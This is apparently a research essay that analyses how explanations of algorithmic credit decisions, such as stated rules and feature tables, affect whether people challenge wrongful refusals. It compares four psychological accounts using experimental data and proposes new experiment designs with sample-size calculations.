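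Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, used a more demanding measure. Their 200 participants classified prices, first alone and then with advice from an AI. Some of them also saw how different features had contributed to the advice. The researchers counted how often participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Such a switch shows that the advice caused the error, whereas a person who agrees with a wrong answer might have chosen it anyway.

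Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which by itself was associated with fewer harmful switches. But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the decision, and both of these were associated with more harmful switches. Opposing effects like these could partly cancel out, which might be why some experiments find no overall change. Helpful switches, from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, showed no comparable pattern.

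The researchers randomised only the explanations, so the roles of trust and responsibility are less certain. People already inclined to follow the AI may simply have given it higher ratings. The finding about responsibility also fits Ana's case poorly, because she was never responsible for the lender's decision.

A field experiment on early-stage ventures is closer to real work. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), reports that 72 of the evaluators were experts and that the proposals addressed a problem in global health. One group worked without AI, another received pass-or-fail recommendations from the language model GPT-4, and the third received the same kind of recommendation with a written rationale.

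Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject a proposal. Adding rationales increased compliance further but didn't make decisions better than recommendations alone. The 2025 paper reports that both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. But Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which only the recommendations without rationales improved decisions. In that version, people who read rationales were less likely to overrule the AI when they should have, and rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have let through.

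This is the best support for the deference account among the recent studies, because the rationales were persuasive prose and gave evaluators no decision rule to apply. However, the effect was stronger for rejections than for passes. People may find a written objection harder to dismiss than written praise, since one serious flaw is enough to reject a proposal. Refusal letters contain only objections, so the stronger effect is the one relevant to applicants.

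### Reasons that contain no information

If people defer because they have been given a reason, the reason shouldn't have to say anything. Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz tested this in 1978 by asking to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. Some requests had no reason, some had a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and some had an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The table shows how many people agreed:

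| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour but had no effect for a large one. People often cite the small-favour result alone, but the large-favour result is more relevant to a loan refusal, because a refusal matters more than a short wait at a photocopier. The small-favour groups also had only about 15 people each.

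Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea on algorithmic explanations in 2019. In a laboratory study, 30 people used a prototype that recommended meals with no explanation, an empty explanation or a real one. The empty explanations appeared to produce about as much trust as the real ones. With so few people in three groups, the study could easily have missed a difference. It also measured how much people said they trusted the system, not whether they would have accepted a bad recommendation.

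There is also evidence that people take in what an explanation says. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings. Some received correct AI advice with a correct explanation, and others received correct advice with a false one. Those who read false explanations did worse, both with the AI's help and later without it. They had learned the wrong way to recognise the styles, which they couldn't have done by merely noticing that an explanation was there.

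Empty reasons may therefore produce some deference, at least when little is at stake, but that deference can't account for the whole effect of explanations.

### How deference differs from rule-following

Suppose the lender refuses Ana and writes that "our system assessed your application using relevant information about you". She has no rule to check, so the rule-following account predicts no effect. Under the deference account, she might still become more willing to accept the refusal, because the lender seems to have had its reasons. On that account, a detailed rule could make her even more willing, but only by making the lender seem more competent or more open.

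Deference should also affect every kind of error. If Ana is more willing to accept whatever the lender decides, she should be slower to dispute a collection account she never had, a programmer's typing 42 instead of 24, and the refusal over the phone bill. Rule-following, by contrast, predicts that a stated rule will help her with the programmer's mistake. The effect on every kind of error also distinguishes deference from the belief that a lender is entitled to set its own rules, since someone who believes that can still object strongly to false data.

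If an explanation makes people more deferential, they should raise fewer false alarms and fewer correct challenges, whatever the explanation contains. If people are instead following a rule in the explanation, false alarms should also fall, but only when people can apply the rule and see that it covers the case. Fewer false alarms after an empty reason would therefore favour deference, while fewer after a usable rule would fit both accounts.

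In most of this research, people use an AI's advice to judge somebody else's case or solve a puzzle. They have no reason to dislike the answer, and accepting it saves them work. Ana wants the loan, so unlike a person rating strangers' CVs, she has a motive to look for faults. The participants in the credit experiment were somewhere in between, since they only imagined being refused.

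## How well each account fits the credit results

The four accounts differ on which errors a fuller notice would hide, so the credit results are relevant to all of them. The percentages below come from the FCA. The entry counts, log-odds, d′ values and margins of error are new calculations from the notices and unadjusted group means in the FCA's annex, and they assume about 2,200 people in each group.

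### The longest table exposed the most rule errors

One way to measure volume is to count each figure or label about the applicant as an entry. In Scenario 4, the data-centric table has 18 entries in six rows, while the features-based and combination tables have one row each, of three and five entries. The algorithm considered four facts in Scenario 5, so those two tables grow to 12 and 20 entries. The percentages show how many people correctly challenged each decision:

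| | Data-centric | Features-based | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input error (Scenario 3) | 18 entries, 92.5% | 3 entries, 95.4% | 5 entries, 95.3% |
| Overreliance (Scenario 4) | 18 entries, 76.8% | 3 entries, 71.5% | 5 entries, 70.9% |
| Neglected feature (Scenario 5) | 18 entries, 51.3% | 12 entries, 40.0% | 20 entries, 36.7% |

The input error results fit the load account, because people found the error slightly more often in the short tables. But volume alone can't explain the gap between the groups. In Scenario 4, people with 18 entries to read challenged the refusal more often than people with three. In Scenario 5, readers of the features-based table did 11 points worse than readers of the data-centric one, even though their table was a third shorter.

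The extra rows in Scenario 4 probably helped because they held the facts that made the refusal look wrong. A defender of the load account could make this point, but it means the effect depends on which facts a notice contains, which is the missing-comparison account.

The step from the features-based to the combination explanation is a better test of volume, because it adds averages and sources and removes nothing. In Scenarios 3 and 4 it added two entries, and correct challenges fell by 0.1 and 0.6 points. In Scenario 5 it added eight entries, and correct challenges fell by 3.3 points. The load account predicts such a drop, but the drop barely exceeds the margin of error of about 3 points, and the researchers hadn't planned the comparison. Readers may instead have accepted the refusal because three of the four averages made the applicant look worse: one late payment against an average of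 0.14, 2% of credit paid off against 47%, and 80% of the limit in use against 38%.

The stated rule did far more harm than its length would suggest. In Scenario 4, it was 19 words long and caused a 12-point drop. In Scenario 5, it had four conditions and about 60 words, and caused a 5-point drop. If limited checking or full working memory explained the harm, the longer rule should have caused the larger drop. The result agrees with the rule-following account.

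But the two applicants differ in much more than the length of the rule. The Scenario 5 rule also showed that the case was borderline. It applied to applicants who had paid off no more than 2% of their credit and were using more than 78% of their limit, and this applicant's figures were 2% and 80%. Only the rule group could see how close the case was to the cutoffs, which may have given some of them a reason to object and offset part of the harm.

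### Two steps from the best group to the worst

The data-centric group made the most correct challenges to both rule errors, and the rule group made the fewest. The combination group lies between them, so it divides the total fall into two steps:

| | Data-centric to combination | Adding the rule | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance (Scenario 4) | 5.9 points | 12.0 points | 17.9 points |
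| Neglected feature (Scenario 5) | 14.6 points | 5.2 points | 19.8 points |

The missing-comparison account can explain only the first step, because adding the rule did not change the table above it. It could therefore explain at most a third of the fall in Scenario 4 and three-quarters of the fall in Scenario 5.

This account is consistent with the larger share in Scenario 5. The £280,000 income was the main reason to think the refusal was wrong, and the shorter list of facts left it out. In Scenario 4 almost everything in the profile favoured the applicant, so readers needed a reminder less. But the first step also showed readers how important each fact was and whether it had counted for or against the applicant. This is information about the algorithm's logic, so the rule-following account could also explain some of the first step's effect.

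The credit results probably had at least two causes. Missing comparisons alone leave most of the Scenario 4 result unexplained, and the stated rule alone doesn't account for most of the result in Scenario 5.

### Whether the rule mainly hid rule errors

If stating a rule makes people check whether the lender followed it, stating the rule should hide rule errors more than input errors. It seems to have done so, since the share of people who challenged the error fell by 12 and 5 points for the two rule errors and by only 2 for the input error. However, 95% of the combination group challenged the input error, and percentages that close to 100 are hard to compare with percentages in the middle of the range.

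Suppose that each reader challenges a decision if they are suspicious enough of it. Nearly everyone who sees a false debt on their own record will be far more suspicious than they need to be to challenge the decision. If a stated rule makes them all slightly less suspicious, most will still challenge it, so the percentage who do will hardly change. In Scenario 4, many more readers were undecided, so the same small drop in suspicion would lead more of them to accept the decision.

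This is a ceiling effect, which can make one influence look like several. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* describes an example from research on why people miss a second target that appears soon after a first. Some experiments seemed to show that a harder first target made this problem worse, but in all of them accuracy on the second target had levelled off close to 100%. The experiments without that ceiling found no such effect.

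Log-odds are a common way to allow for a ceiling. The odds of a challenge are the share of people who challenged divided by the share who didn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

For the input error, the odds were 95.3 / 4.7, or 20.3, in the combination group and 93.0 / 7.0, or 13.3, in the rule group. The logarithms are 3.01 and 2.59, so the log-odds fell by 0.42. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and a given change in them represents fewer percentage points near 0% or 100% than near 50%. The table gives the effect of adding the rule on three scales:

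| | Correct challenges | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds | Rise in missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input error | 95.3% to 93.0% | 2.3 | 0.42 | 49% |
| Overreliance | 70.9% to 58.9% | 12.0 | 0.53 | 41% |
| Neglected feature | 36.7% to 31.5% | 5.2 | 0.23 | 8% |

In log-odds, the effect on the input error lies between the effects on the two rule errors, so the harm no longer looks concentrated on rule errors. A fall of 0.53, as in Scenario 4, would have taken challenges to the input error from 95.3% to 92.3%, and they fell to 93.0%. The estimated effect on the input error has a margin of error of about 0.26 either way, so the true effect could be as large as the effect for overreliance or as small as the effect for the neglected feature. The last column counts the people who failed to challenge, and by that measure the rule harmed detection of the input error most.

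These figures don't contradict each other. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan use simulated data about a mentoring programme to show how the same results can support opposite conclusions. The programme cut resignations from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff. The reduction was larger for on-site staff in percentage points but larger for remote staff in log-odds. Rohrer and Arslan recommend choosing a scale that suits the question and, where more than one is defensible, reporting the results on the others too.

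Percentage points suit a regulator who wants to know how many more wrongly refused customers would miss an error, and on that measure the rule did by far the most harm in Scenario 4. But the accounts concern what happens in a reader's mind, and nobody has measured how suspicion turns into challenges. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, explain a warning that the psychologist Geoff Loftus gave in 1978. If an influence affects two results in the same direction but by different amounts, a change of scale can often remove the difference, so the difference alone is weak evidence about the mental process behind it. The rule's larger effect on Scenario 4 than on the input error is a difference of this kind.

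The difference between the two rule errors depends less on the choice of scale, because overreliance shows the larger effect on all three. The results for the features-based group are more robust still, because changing the scale can alter the size of these effects but not their direction. This group challenged the input error more often than the data-centric group did, and both rule errors less often. The increase for the input error is hard for the deference account to explain, because that account predicts fewer challenges to every kind of error.

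The FCA analysed each scenario separately and published no test of whether the rule's effect differed between them. Its results therefore show that the rule reduced correct challenges to all three errors, but not that it hid rule errors in particular.

### The lender never broke its rule

In Scenario 3, the lender followed its own rule but used a false figure for collection accounts. The scenario therefore does not test whether people can catch a lender breaking its rule. Checking the rule against the notice reveals nothing wrong, and a reader can find the error only by looking at the profile.

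The features-based, combination and rule notices in Scenario 3 are word-for-word the same as those in Scenario 4, and only the profiles differ. Someone who read only the notice would have had no reason to treat the two cases differently, yet 93.0% of the rule group challenged the refusal in Scenario 3 and 58.9% in Scenario 4. At least 34% of the group must therefore have challenged the first refusal but not the second.

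This limits how much one version of the rule-following account can explain. Anyone who checked the rule only against the lender's figures would have accepted the decision in both scenarios, but only 7% of the rule group failed to challenge Scenario 3. So if people read both notices in the same way, no more than 7% can have checked only those figures. Yet 41% failed to challenge Scenario 4. Most of them had probably looked at the profile, found the collection account there too, and seen that the rule covered it. They either didn't weigh the collection account against the rest of the profile or decided it wasn't their place to object.

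That reading fits Scenario 4 well but makes the small fall in Scenario 3 harder to explain. A person who applies the rule to her own facts should notice that she has no collection accounts and should have passed. Stating the rule should therefore have increased challenges, or at least not reduced them, but they fell by 2.3 points. A few readers checking only the lender's figures could have caused the fall, as could distraction or slightly more deference.

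The load and rule-following accounts predict that a short rule helps people catch application errors, where the system ignores the rule, but the deference account doesn't. The results can't show whether it does, because none of the five scenarios contained an application error. The FCA's main note says the rule impaired judgment of incorrect decisions "regardless of the error type", but that covers only the types in the experiment. People might have used the same rule very effectively to catch an application error.

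### Ability to judge and willingness to challenge

To tell whether the rule made people worse at judging or more reluctant to object, d′ needs a companion measure of willingness to challenge, called the criterion, c. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI systems, which is close to what the participants were doing. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formula for the criterion:

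c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the rate of correct challenges and F is the rate of false alarms. People lean towards accepting decisions when c is positive and towards challenging them when it is negative.

Scenario 4 can supply H. For F, the only correct rejection is Scenario 2, which 93.7% of the combination group accepted. Treating the remaining 6.3% as false alarms gives, for the combination group:

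d′ = z(0.709) − z(0.063) = 0.550 + 1.530 = 2.08

c = −½ (0.550 − 1.530) = 0.49

And for the rule group:

d′ = z(0.589) − z(0.065) = 0.225 + 1.514 = 1.74

c = −½ (0.225 − 1.514) = 0.64

So d′ fell from about 2.1 to 1.7, and the criterion moved towards accepting. The fall in d′ is 0.34, with a margin of error of about 0.14. The figures for all four groups are:

| | Correct challenges, Scenario 4 | False alarms, Scenario 2 | d′ | c |
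|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centric | 76.8% | 6.4% | 2.25 | 0.39 |
| Features-based | 71.5% | 5.0% | 2.21 | 0.54 |
| Combination | 70.9% | 6.3% | 2.08 | 0.49 |
| Combination + rule | 58.9% | 6.5% | 1.74 | 0.64 |

False alarms barely changed, so d′ and c changed almost entirely because z(H) fell. A fall in z(H) lowers d′ by its full amount and raises c by half of it. The formulas produce this pattern whenever correct challenges fall and false alarms hold steady, so the higher c is not separate evidence that the rule made people more deferential as well as worse at judging.

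A better test is to compare the results with what would have happened if the rule had changed only people's willingness to challenge. Correct challenges fell from 70.9% to 58.9%. If d′ had stayed at 2.08, false alarms would have fallen too, from 6.3% to about 3.2%. They were actually 6.5%, and groups this large should have been enough to detect a change of 3 percentage points. Taken at face value, this counts against deference as the main reason the rule did harm. It also counts slightly against the rule-following account, which predicts fewer false alarms too.

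But the result depends on the 6.3% being people who really thought the refusal was wrong. Some of them had dropped out, and others had answered "I don't know", which was scored the same as a challenge. Some may have clicked without reading. If only 1% or 2% were real challengers, false alarms could barely have fallen, no matter how deferential people became.

Uncertain answers could also distort the Scenario 4 figures. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of the combination group and 15% of the rule group had answered "I don't know". Among people who decided, the challenge rates would then be 75% and 69%, a gap of about 5 points instead of 12. The rule would have made people unsure more than it made them accept. The FCA's data dictionary lists only "Accept" and "Challenge" as values for each judgment. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*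 (2026), which asked participants whether a teammate was a person or an AI, counted "Not sure" answers in neither category when calculating d′. A similar analysis of the credit data could show how much uncertain answers affect the gap.

Each participant also judged only one wrong decision and one right one, which is too few to measure an individual's d′ usefully. The correction used in the teammate study adds half a response to the count of positive answers and one to the number of trials, which avoids rates of exactly 0% or 100%. With one trial of each type, the only possible rates are 25% and 75%, and a person's d′ can only be −1.35, 0 or 1.35. The group figures are more precise, but they don't show how the change was distributed. Everyone may have become slightly worse at judging, or most people may have judged as well as before while a minority confirmed that the lender had followed its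 rule without checking anything else.

The level of d′ also reflects the choice of cases. Scenario 2's applicant has four collection accounts and Scenario 4's earns £180,000, so it isn't surprising that people could tell them apart. The fall in d′ is more meaningful than its starting point because both groups saw the same two applicants. The fall also doesn't seem to depend on the bell-shaped curves that d′ assumes. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses an alternative called A′, which makes no such assumption and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. A′ also falls when the rule is added, from 0.90 to 0.86.

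Between the data-centric and features-based groups, by contrast, d′ hardly changes, from 2.25 to 2.21, while c rises from 0.39 to 0.54. We would expect this pattern if the features-based explanation made people more willing to accept refusals without making them worse at judging them. But the pattern depends on a 1.4-point difference in false alarms, which the FCA found was not statistically significant. If the two groups had raised false alarms equally often, most of the change would have appeared in d′ instead.

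### The reasons people gave for challenging

The reasons that challengers picked offer another way to compare the accounts. Multiplying the share of challengers who named the right fault by the challenge rate gives the share of the whole group who did both:

| | Data-centric | Features-based | Combination | Combination + rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input error, % of challengers | 69 | 80 | 78 | 79 |
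| Input error, % of everyone | 64 | 76 | 74 | 73 |
| Overreliance, % of challengers | 19 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| Overreliance, % of everyone | 15 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| Neglected feature, % of challengers | 61 | 41 | 45 | 44 |
| Neglected feature, % of everyone | 31 | 16 | 17 | 14 |

Percentages calculated among challengers are hard to compare across groups because an explanation can change who challenges. If a notice discourages only people with vague complaints, the remaining challengers will name the right fault more often, even though nobody understands the decision any better. Assigning people to groups at random doesn't prevent this, because people still chose whether to challenge. Percentages calculated among everyone in each group avoid this problem, but they combine whether people objected with whether they knew why.

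The load account easily explains why more people identified the false fact with the shorter tables. So does the fact that these tables labelled the collection account "most important" and indicated that it had counted against the applicant, which showed readers where to look. The number of entries alone made little difference, since readers of the combination table did about as well as readers of the features-based one, which had two fewer entries.

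For the neglected feature, the change was larger and in the other direction. Moving from the data-centric to the features-based explanation reduced challenges by 11 points, but reduced the share of the group who challenged and named the neglected feature by 15 points. Selection can explain at most 11 of those 15 points, even if everyone who stopped challenging would have named that feature. Some of the people who still challenged must therefore have done so for other reasons.

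The features-based table should have made this fault easier to name, because the missing income row was a clue that the algorithm had ignored income. According to the missing-comparison account, fewer people named it because they had no income row in front of them. Another possible reason is that the answer options overlapped. The annex doesn't give the other reasons people chose in Scenario 5, so there is no way to tell.

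Adding the rule changed the share of challengers who named the right fault by only 1 point for each error. In Scenario 5, the rule lowered the challenge rate by about 5 points, and roughly half of that drop was among people who would have named the neglected feature. So the rule reduced well-founded and confused objections about equally. The rule-following account predicts this if people stop looking for a fault once they have confirmed that the rule applies, but general deference could produce the same result.

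The reasons people gave for accepting a decision might have been more useful, because the rule reduced the number of challengers. If the rule had made people more deferential, more of those who accepted should have said they trusted the decision. The researchers asked people why they accepted, but their annex reports only the reasons for challenging.

### The accounts compared with the findings

The rule-following account fits the most findings, partly because it makes no firm prediction about input errors. In the table, "limited" means that only one version of an account fits the finding, or that the account needs an extra assumption to fit it.

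| Finding | Load | Rule-following | Missing comparison | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter tables slightly improved detection of the input error | Fits | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | Conflicts |
| The data-centric group challenged rule errors most often | Conflicts, if only volume matters | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Adding the rule cost 12 points for overreliance | Limited: distraction only | Fits | Can't explain | Fits |
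| Adding the rule also reduced challenges to the input error | Fits | Limited: only if people checked the lender's figures | Can't explain | Fits |
| The longer rule did less harm than the shorter one | Conflicts, except for distraction | Fits | No prediction | No prediction |
| False alarms stayed the same when the rule was added | Fits | Conflicts weakly | Fits | Conflicts weakly |
| Fewer people named the neglected feature when the table left out income | No firm prediction | Limited: if people considered only the listed facts | Fits | No prediction |

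## Experiments that could tell the accounts apart

The credit experiment couldn't separate the accounts because its notices differed in several ways at once and none of its decisions contained an application error. A new experiment could vary the length, the rule and the facts independently, and include decisions with application errors.

### Eight versions of one notice

Suppose researchers begin with a plain notice, which gives the outcome and a table of the facts the algorithm used, with the average for past applicants beside each one. They can then add any combination of three things:

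- the decision rule
- a neutral filler sentence of the same length
- the facts that the algorithm had but didn't use, also with averages

Each of the three additions is either present or absent, so there are eight versions. The researchers would randomly assign each participant one version for the whole experiment, because a person who has read a lender's rule in one notice can't forget it before reading the next.

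The filler has to resemble the rule in form and appearance as well as length. In Scenario 4 of the credit experiment, the rule was a 19-word "if... then" sentence containing a threshold. A fair match would be "If a customer calls our helpline on a weekday before 9 in the morning then Play the recorded message", printed in the same place and typeface.

Even so, people may learn to ignore the filler. Most readers will skip a fourth sentence about helplines after seeing three, whereas the rule stays relevant every time. The filler would then look harmless even if clutter does hide errors. Researchers could reduce this problem by changing the filler's topic from notice to notice. They could also analyze each person's first notice separately, since no learning has happened by then.

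Every participant should know which facts the algorithm used, unlike readers of the data-centric table. Any extra rows of unused facts should appear under a heading such as "Other information we hold about you", so that they add comparisons without hiding anything about the lender's logic.

### Four kinds of decision

All participants would judge the same mix of decisions. One set of refusals, based on Ana's 24-month rule, could look like this:

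| Decision | Applicant's profile | Collection account in the notice | What reveals the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal | Account 17 months old, poor record otherwise | 17 months old | No error |
| Input error | No account, average record | 17 months old | The profile |
| Application error | Account 40 months old, average record | 40 months old | The rule's threshold |
| Rule error | Account 17 months old, excellent record otherwise | 17 months old | The facts the rule ignores |

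The correct refusal and the rule error involve the same collection account, so their notices are identical unless the lender displays the unused facts. A participant who checks only whether the rule covers the applicant will treat the two cases alike, which gives a d′ of zero. A participant who weighs the whole profile will challenge only the rule error. The credit experiment had no such pair, so it provided little evidence about false alarms.

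The application error must be tested with an average record for a different reason. If the record were excellent, people might challenge the refusal because it seemed harsh, without noticing that the lender had broken its rule.

The mix should also include some acceptances, and more right decisions than wrong ones, so that people aren't more suspicious than they would be of a real lender.

### What each account predicts

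The table below shows how often people should correctly challenge rule errors, compared with the plain notice, if each account were the whole explanation.

| Added to the plain notice | Load | Rule-following | Missing comparison | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Filler | Lower | Same | Same | Same |
| Rule | Lower, as with filler | Much lower | Same | Lower |
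| Rule and filler | Lower still | As with rule alone | Same | As with rule alone |
| Unused facts | Unclear | No firm prediction | Higher | Same |
| Unused facts and filler | Lower than with unused facts alone | As with unused facts alone | Higher | Same |
| Unused facts and rule | Lower than with unused facts alone | Much lower than with unused facts alone | Higher | Lower |
| All three | Lowest of the four with unused facts | As without filler | Higher | Lower |

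The load account makes no clear prediction about the unused facts because they lengthen the notice but also help to show that the rule is poor. The clearest test of the account is whether the filler makes errors as hard to detect as the rule does.

Rule-following and deference make similar predictions about rule errors, so an experiment has to use the other decisions to tell them apart. The next table shows how each account predicts challenges will change when the lender states a short rule, and which result would be the strongest evidence against that account.

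| Account | Input errors | Application errors | False alarms | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Slightly lower | Higher | Same | The rule hides rule errors but equally prominent filler doesn't |
| Rule-following | No firm prediction | Much higher | Lower | The filler hides rule errors as much as the rule does |
| Missing comparison | Same | No prediction | Same | Displaying the unused facts doesn't help people find rule errors |
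| Deference | Lower | Lower | Lower | The rule hides rule errors but leaves false alarms and input errors unchanged |

These results would rule out an account as the main explanation, but it could still contribute. If the filler lowered correct challenges by 4 points and the rule lowered them by 12, about a third of the rule's harm would come from adding a sentence of any kind. People might also defer to a lender that states its rule and still use the rule to catch application errors, so challenges to those errors would rise, but by less than they would without deference.

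The design can also show whether seeing the rule changes what people do with the unused facts. If people stop thinking once they confirm that the rule covers the applicant, the extra rows should help them less than they help people who haven't seen the rule. If the missing-comparison account is enough by itself, the rows should help both groups equally.

### Asking people whether the rule is good

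Comparing the notices can show that a stated rule hides errors more than filler does, but not that it does so by changing the question people ask themselves. To test that, before each decision researchers could ask some participants "Was the rule applied correctly?", others "Is this a good rule?", and the rest neither question. For participants who haven't seen the rule, the questions would refer to "the lender's method" instead.

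Asking people whether the rule is good doesn't change the notice, so the rule, the facts and the lender's apparent expertise stay the same. If correct challenges to rule errors return to the level found when people don't see the rule, people evidently could judge the rule but hadn't been doing so. Asking whether the lender applied the rule correctly should have little effect on how often people challenge rule errors, because under the rule-following account, people who see the rule are already asking this.

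But any question also interrupts people, slows them down and suggests that something may be wrong. These effects alone could increase challenges, so the experiment needs another group that gets a general request, such as "Please check this decision carefully before answering". If the general request works as well as the question about the rule, people only needed more time or encouragement, which would fit load or deference better. If rule-following is the cause, the question about the rule should work better, and its advantage should be larger among people who have seen the rule.

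Some people may take the question "Is this a good rule?" as a hint to object to everything, so recovery is real only if challenges to rule errors increase without a matching rise in false alarms.

Distraction is harder to rule out, because someone who asks whether a rule is good will probably look back at the applicant's profile. A fifth group could get the instruction "Please reread your profile before answering". If people had overlooked the high income, rereading should help as much as the question about the rule. If they were checking whether the lender had followed its rule, they might find the collection account and accept the refusal more confidently.

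Researchers could tell a sixth group that a bad rule is a valid reason to challenge a decision. If this leads many more people to challenge the rule than asking them whether it is good, many had already noticed the flaw but thought the lender was entitled to use the rule.

### Evidence on prompts to think before accepting

Researchers have already tested prompts, called cognitive forcing functions, that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, traces the idea to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation. A system might delay its advice or require people to give their own answer first.

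Buçinca and colleagues, who ran the food experiment with ingredient lists, tested such prompts in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People who had to think first relied on wrong AI recommendations less than people who only received explanations. But people tended to like and trust a design less if it helped them perform better. The prompts most helped people high in need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

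Later results are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects, but finds that several other interventions had neutral or negative effects. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing prompts did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

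Most of these prompts resemble the general request to take care, because they make people slow down without telling them what to think about. Since some of them worked, the proposed experiment can't assume that a general request does nothing. The failures fit with rule-following, since people can think hard about the wrong question, but they also fit with people not making the effort.

Requiring people to answer before they see any advice might be a good remedy, but it would be a poor control because it gives people more than extra time. If Ana had to decide whether she was a good borrower before reading the lender's notice, she would already have answered the question that matters for detecting a rule error. Researchers should also measure need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking, at the start, because a prompt that works only for people who score high could help them a great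 deal and still have a small average effect.

### Defining a rule error without relying on opinion

Instead of relying on their own predictions, as the credit researchers did, researchers could define rule errors by what happened to real borrowers.

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, took this approach with criminal defendants. They drew 300 at random from a public dataset that recorded whether each person had reoffended, and asked participants to estimate the risk of reoffending. They graded each estimate with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A 70% estimate for a defendant who reoffended would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, where zero is perfect.

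A group's record is a safer basis for judging a refusal than one borrower's outcome. A borrower with a 4% risk of missing a payment will still miss one about once in 25 times, and that doesn't make the refusal right. Suppose a lender aims to refuse people whose risk is above 10%, and its rule refuses everyone with a recent collection account. Of those people, 25% miss a payment. But among 500 of them who also have a high income, no late payments and low card use, only 4% do, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. Refusing this group is clearly wrong by the lender's own standard. The researchers could draw rule errors at random from this group, and correct refusals from other groups the rule covers whose risk is well above 10%.

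Lenders usually don't know whether the people they refused would have repaid. Credit files help, because someone refused by one lender may borrow from another. But the people who find another lender may be better risks than those who don't, so researchers should prefer records from a period when a lender accepted both kinds of applicant.

This definition replaces the researchers' opinion about each applicant with a published threshold and a set of records. It doesn't settle whether 10% is the right threshold. It also covers only rules that predict badly, so it misses rules that predict well but are unfair, for example because they penalise people for where they live.

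### Why one case per error isn't enough

Even with a sound definition, one example can't represent a whole type of error. In the credit experiment, stating the rule reduced correct challenges by 12.0 points in one rule-error case and 5.2 points in the other. Recruiting more people would make both numbers more precise, but it wouldn't show what would happen with a third applicant.

The average of the two effects is 8.6 points. If we treat these cases as a random sample of rule errors, the standard error of that average is half the difference between them, or 3.4 points. With only two cases, the 95% confidence interval extends 12.7 standard errors, or 43 points, either way. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence about its two applicants but almost none about the average effect across rule errors.

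Adding cases would quickly reduce the margin of error. The two effects have a standard deviation of about 4.8 points. If that were typical, 16 cases would bring the margin down to about 2.6 points, ignoring the uncertainty from sampling people. The cases should also involve different rules, since we would learn little about other rules from 16 applicants rejected under the same 24-month rule.

The analysis then has to treat cases as a sample, just as it treats people. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument in 1973 about experiments on words, which often tested a few words and drew conclusions about language in general. A suitable model for one type of error is:

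log-odds of a challenge = a + b × rule + person + case + (case effect × rule)

"Rule" is 1 if the lender states its rule and 0 otherwise, and b is the average effect of stating it. "Person" accounts for some people challenging more readily than others, and "case" accounts for some errors being more obvious. The last term accounts for stating the rule doing more harm in some cases than in others. If researchers leave it out, they assume that stating the rule has the same effect in every case, and the result will look more certain than it is.

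One person can judge many cases. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, each of the 559 participants assessed 30 defendants, and the researchers used statistical models that accounted for repeated predictions by the same person and about the same defendant. In the credit version, each person could judge four cases of each error and a larger number of correct decisions, all drawn from a larger pool of cases.

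### How many people the experiment needs

Several of the important tests are interactions, meaning that they ask whether one change matters more in the presence of another. For example, does asking "Is this a good rule?" instead of making the general request help people who have seen the rule more than people who haven't? With two versions of the notice and two prompts, there are four groups, or cells, and the interaction is:

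interaction = (specific − general, with the rule) − (specific − general, without it)

Each term is a share of people who challenge correctly. If each cell has n people and the true share is near p, each share has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The variances of four separate groups add up, so the interaction has a variance of 4p(1 − p)/n. The number of people per cell is therefore:

n = 4p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

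The size of the interaction is d, written as a proportion. The value 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call 80% power. A sensible value for p is 0.65, about midway between the 71% and 59% who challenged Scenario 4 without and with the rule. For a 5-point interaction:

n = 4 × 0.65 × 0.35 × 7.84 / 0.05² = about 2,850

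| Interaction to detect | People per cell | Total for four cells |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2,850 | 11,400 |
| 6 points | 1,980 | 7,900 |
| 10 points | 710 | 2,850 |

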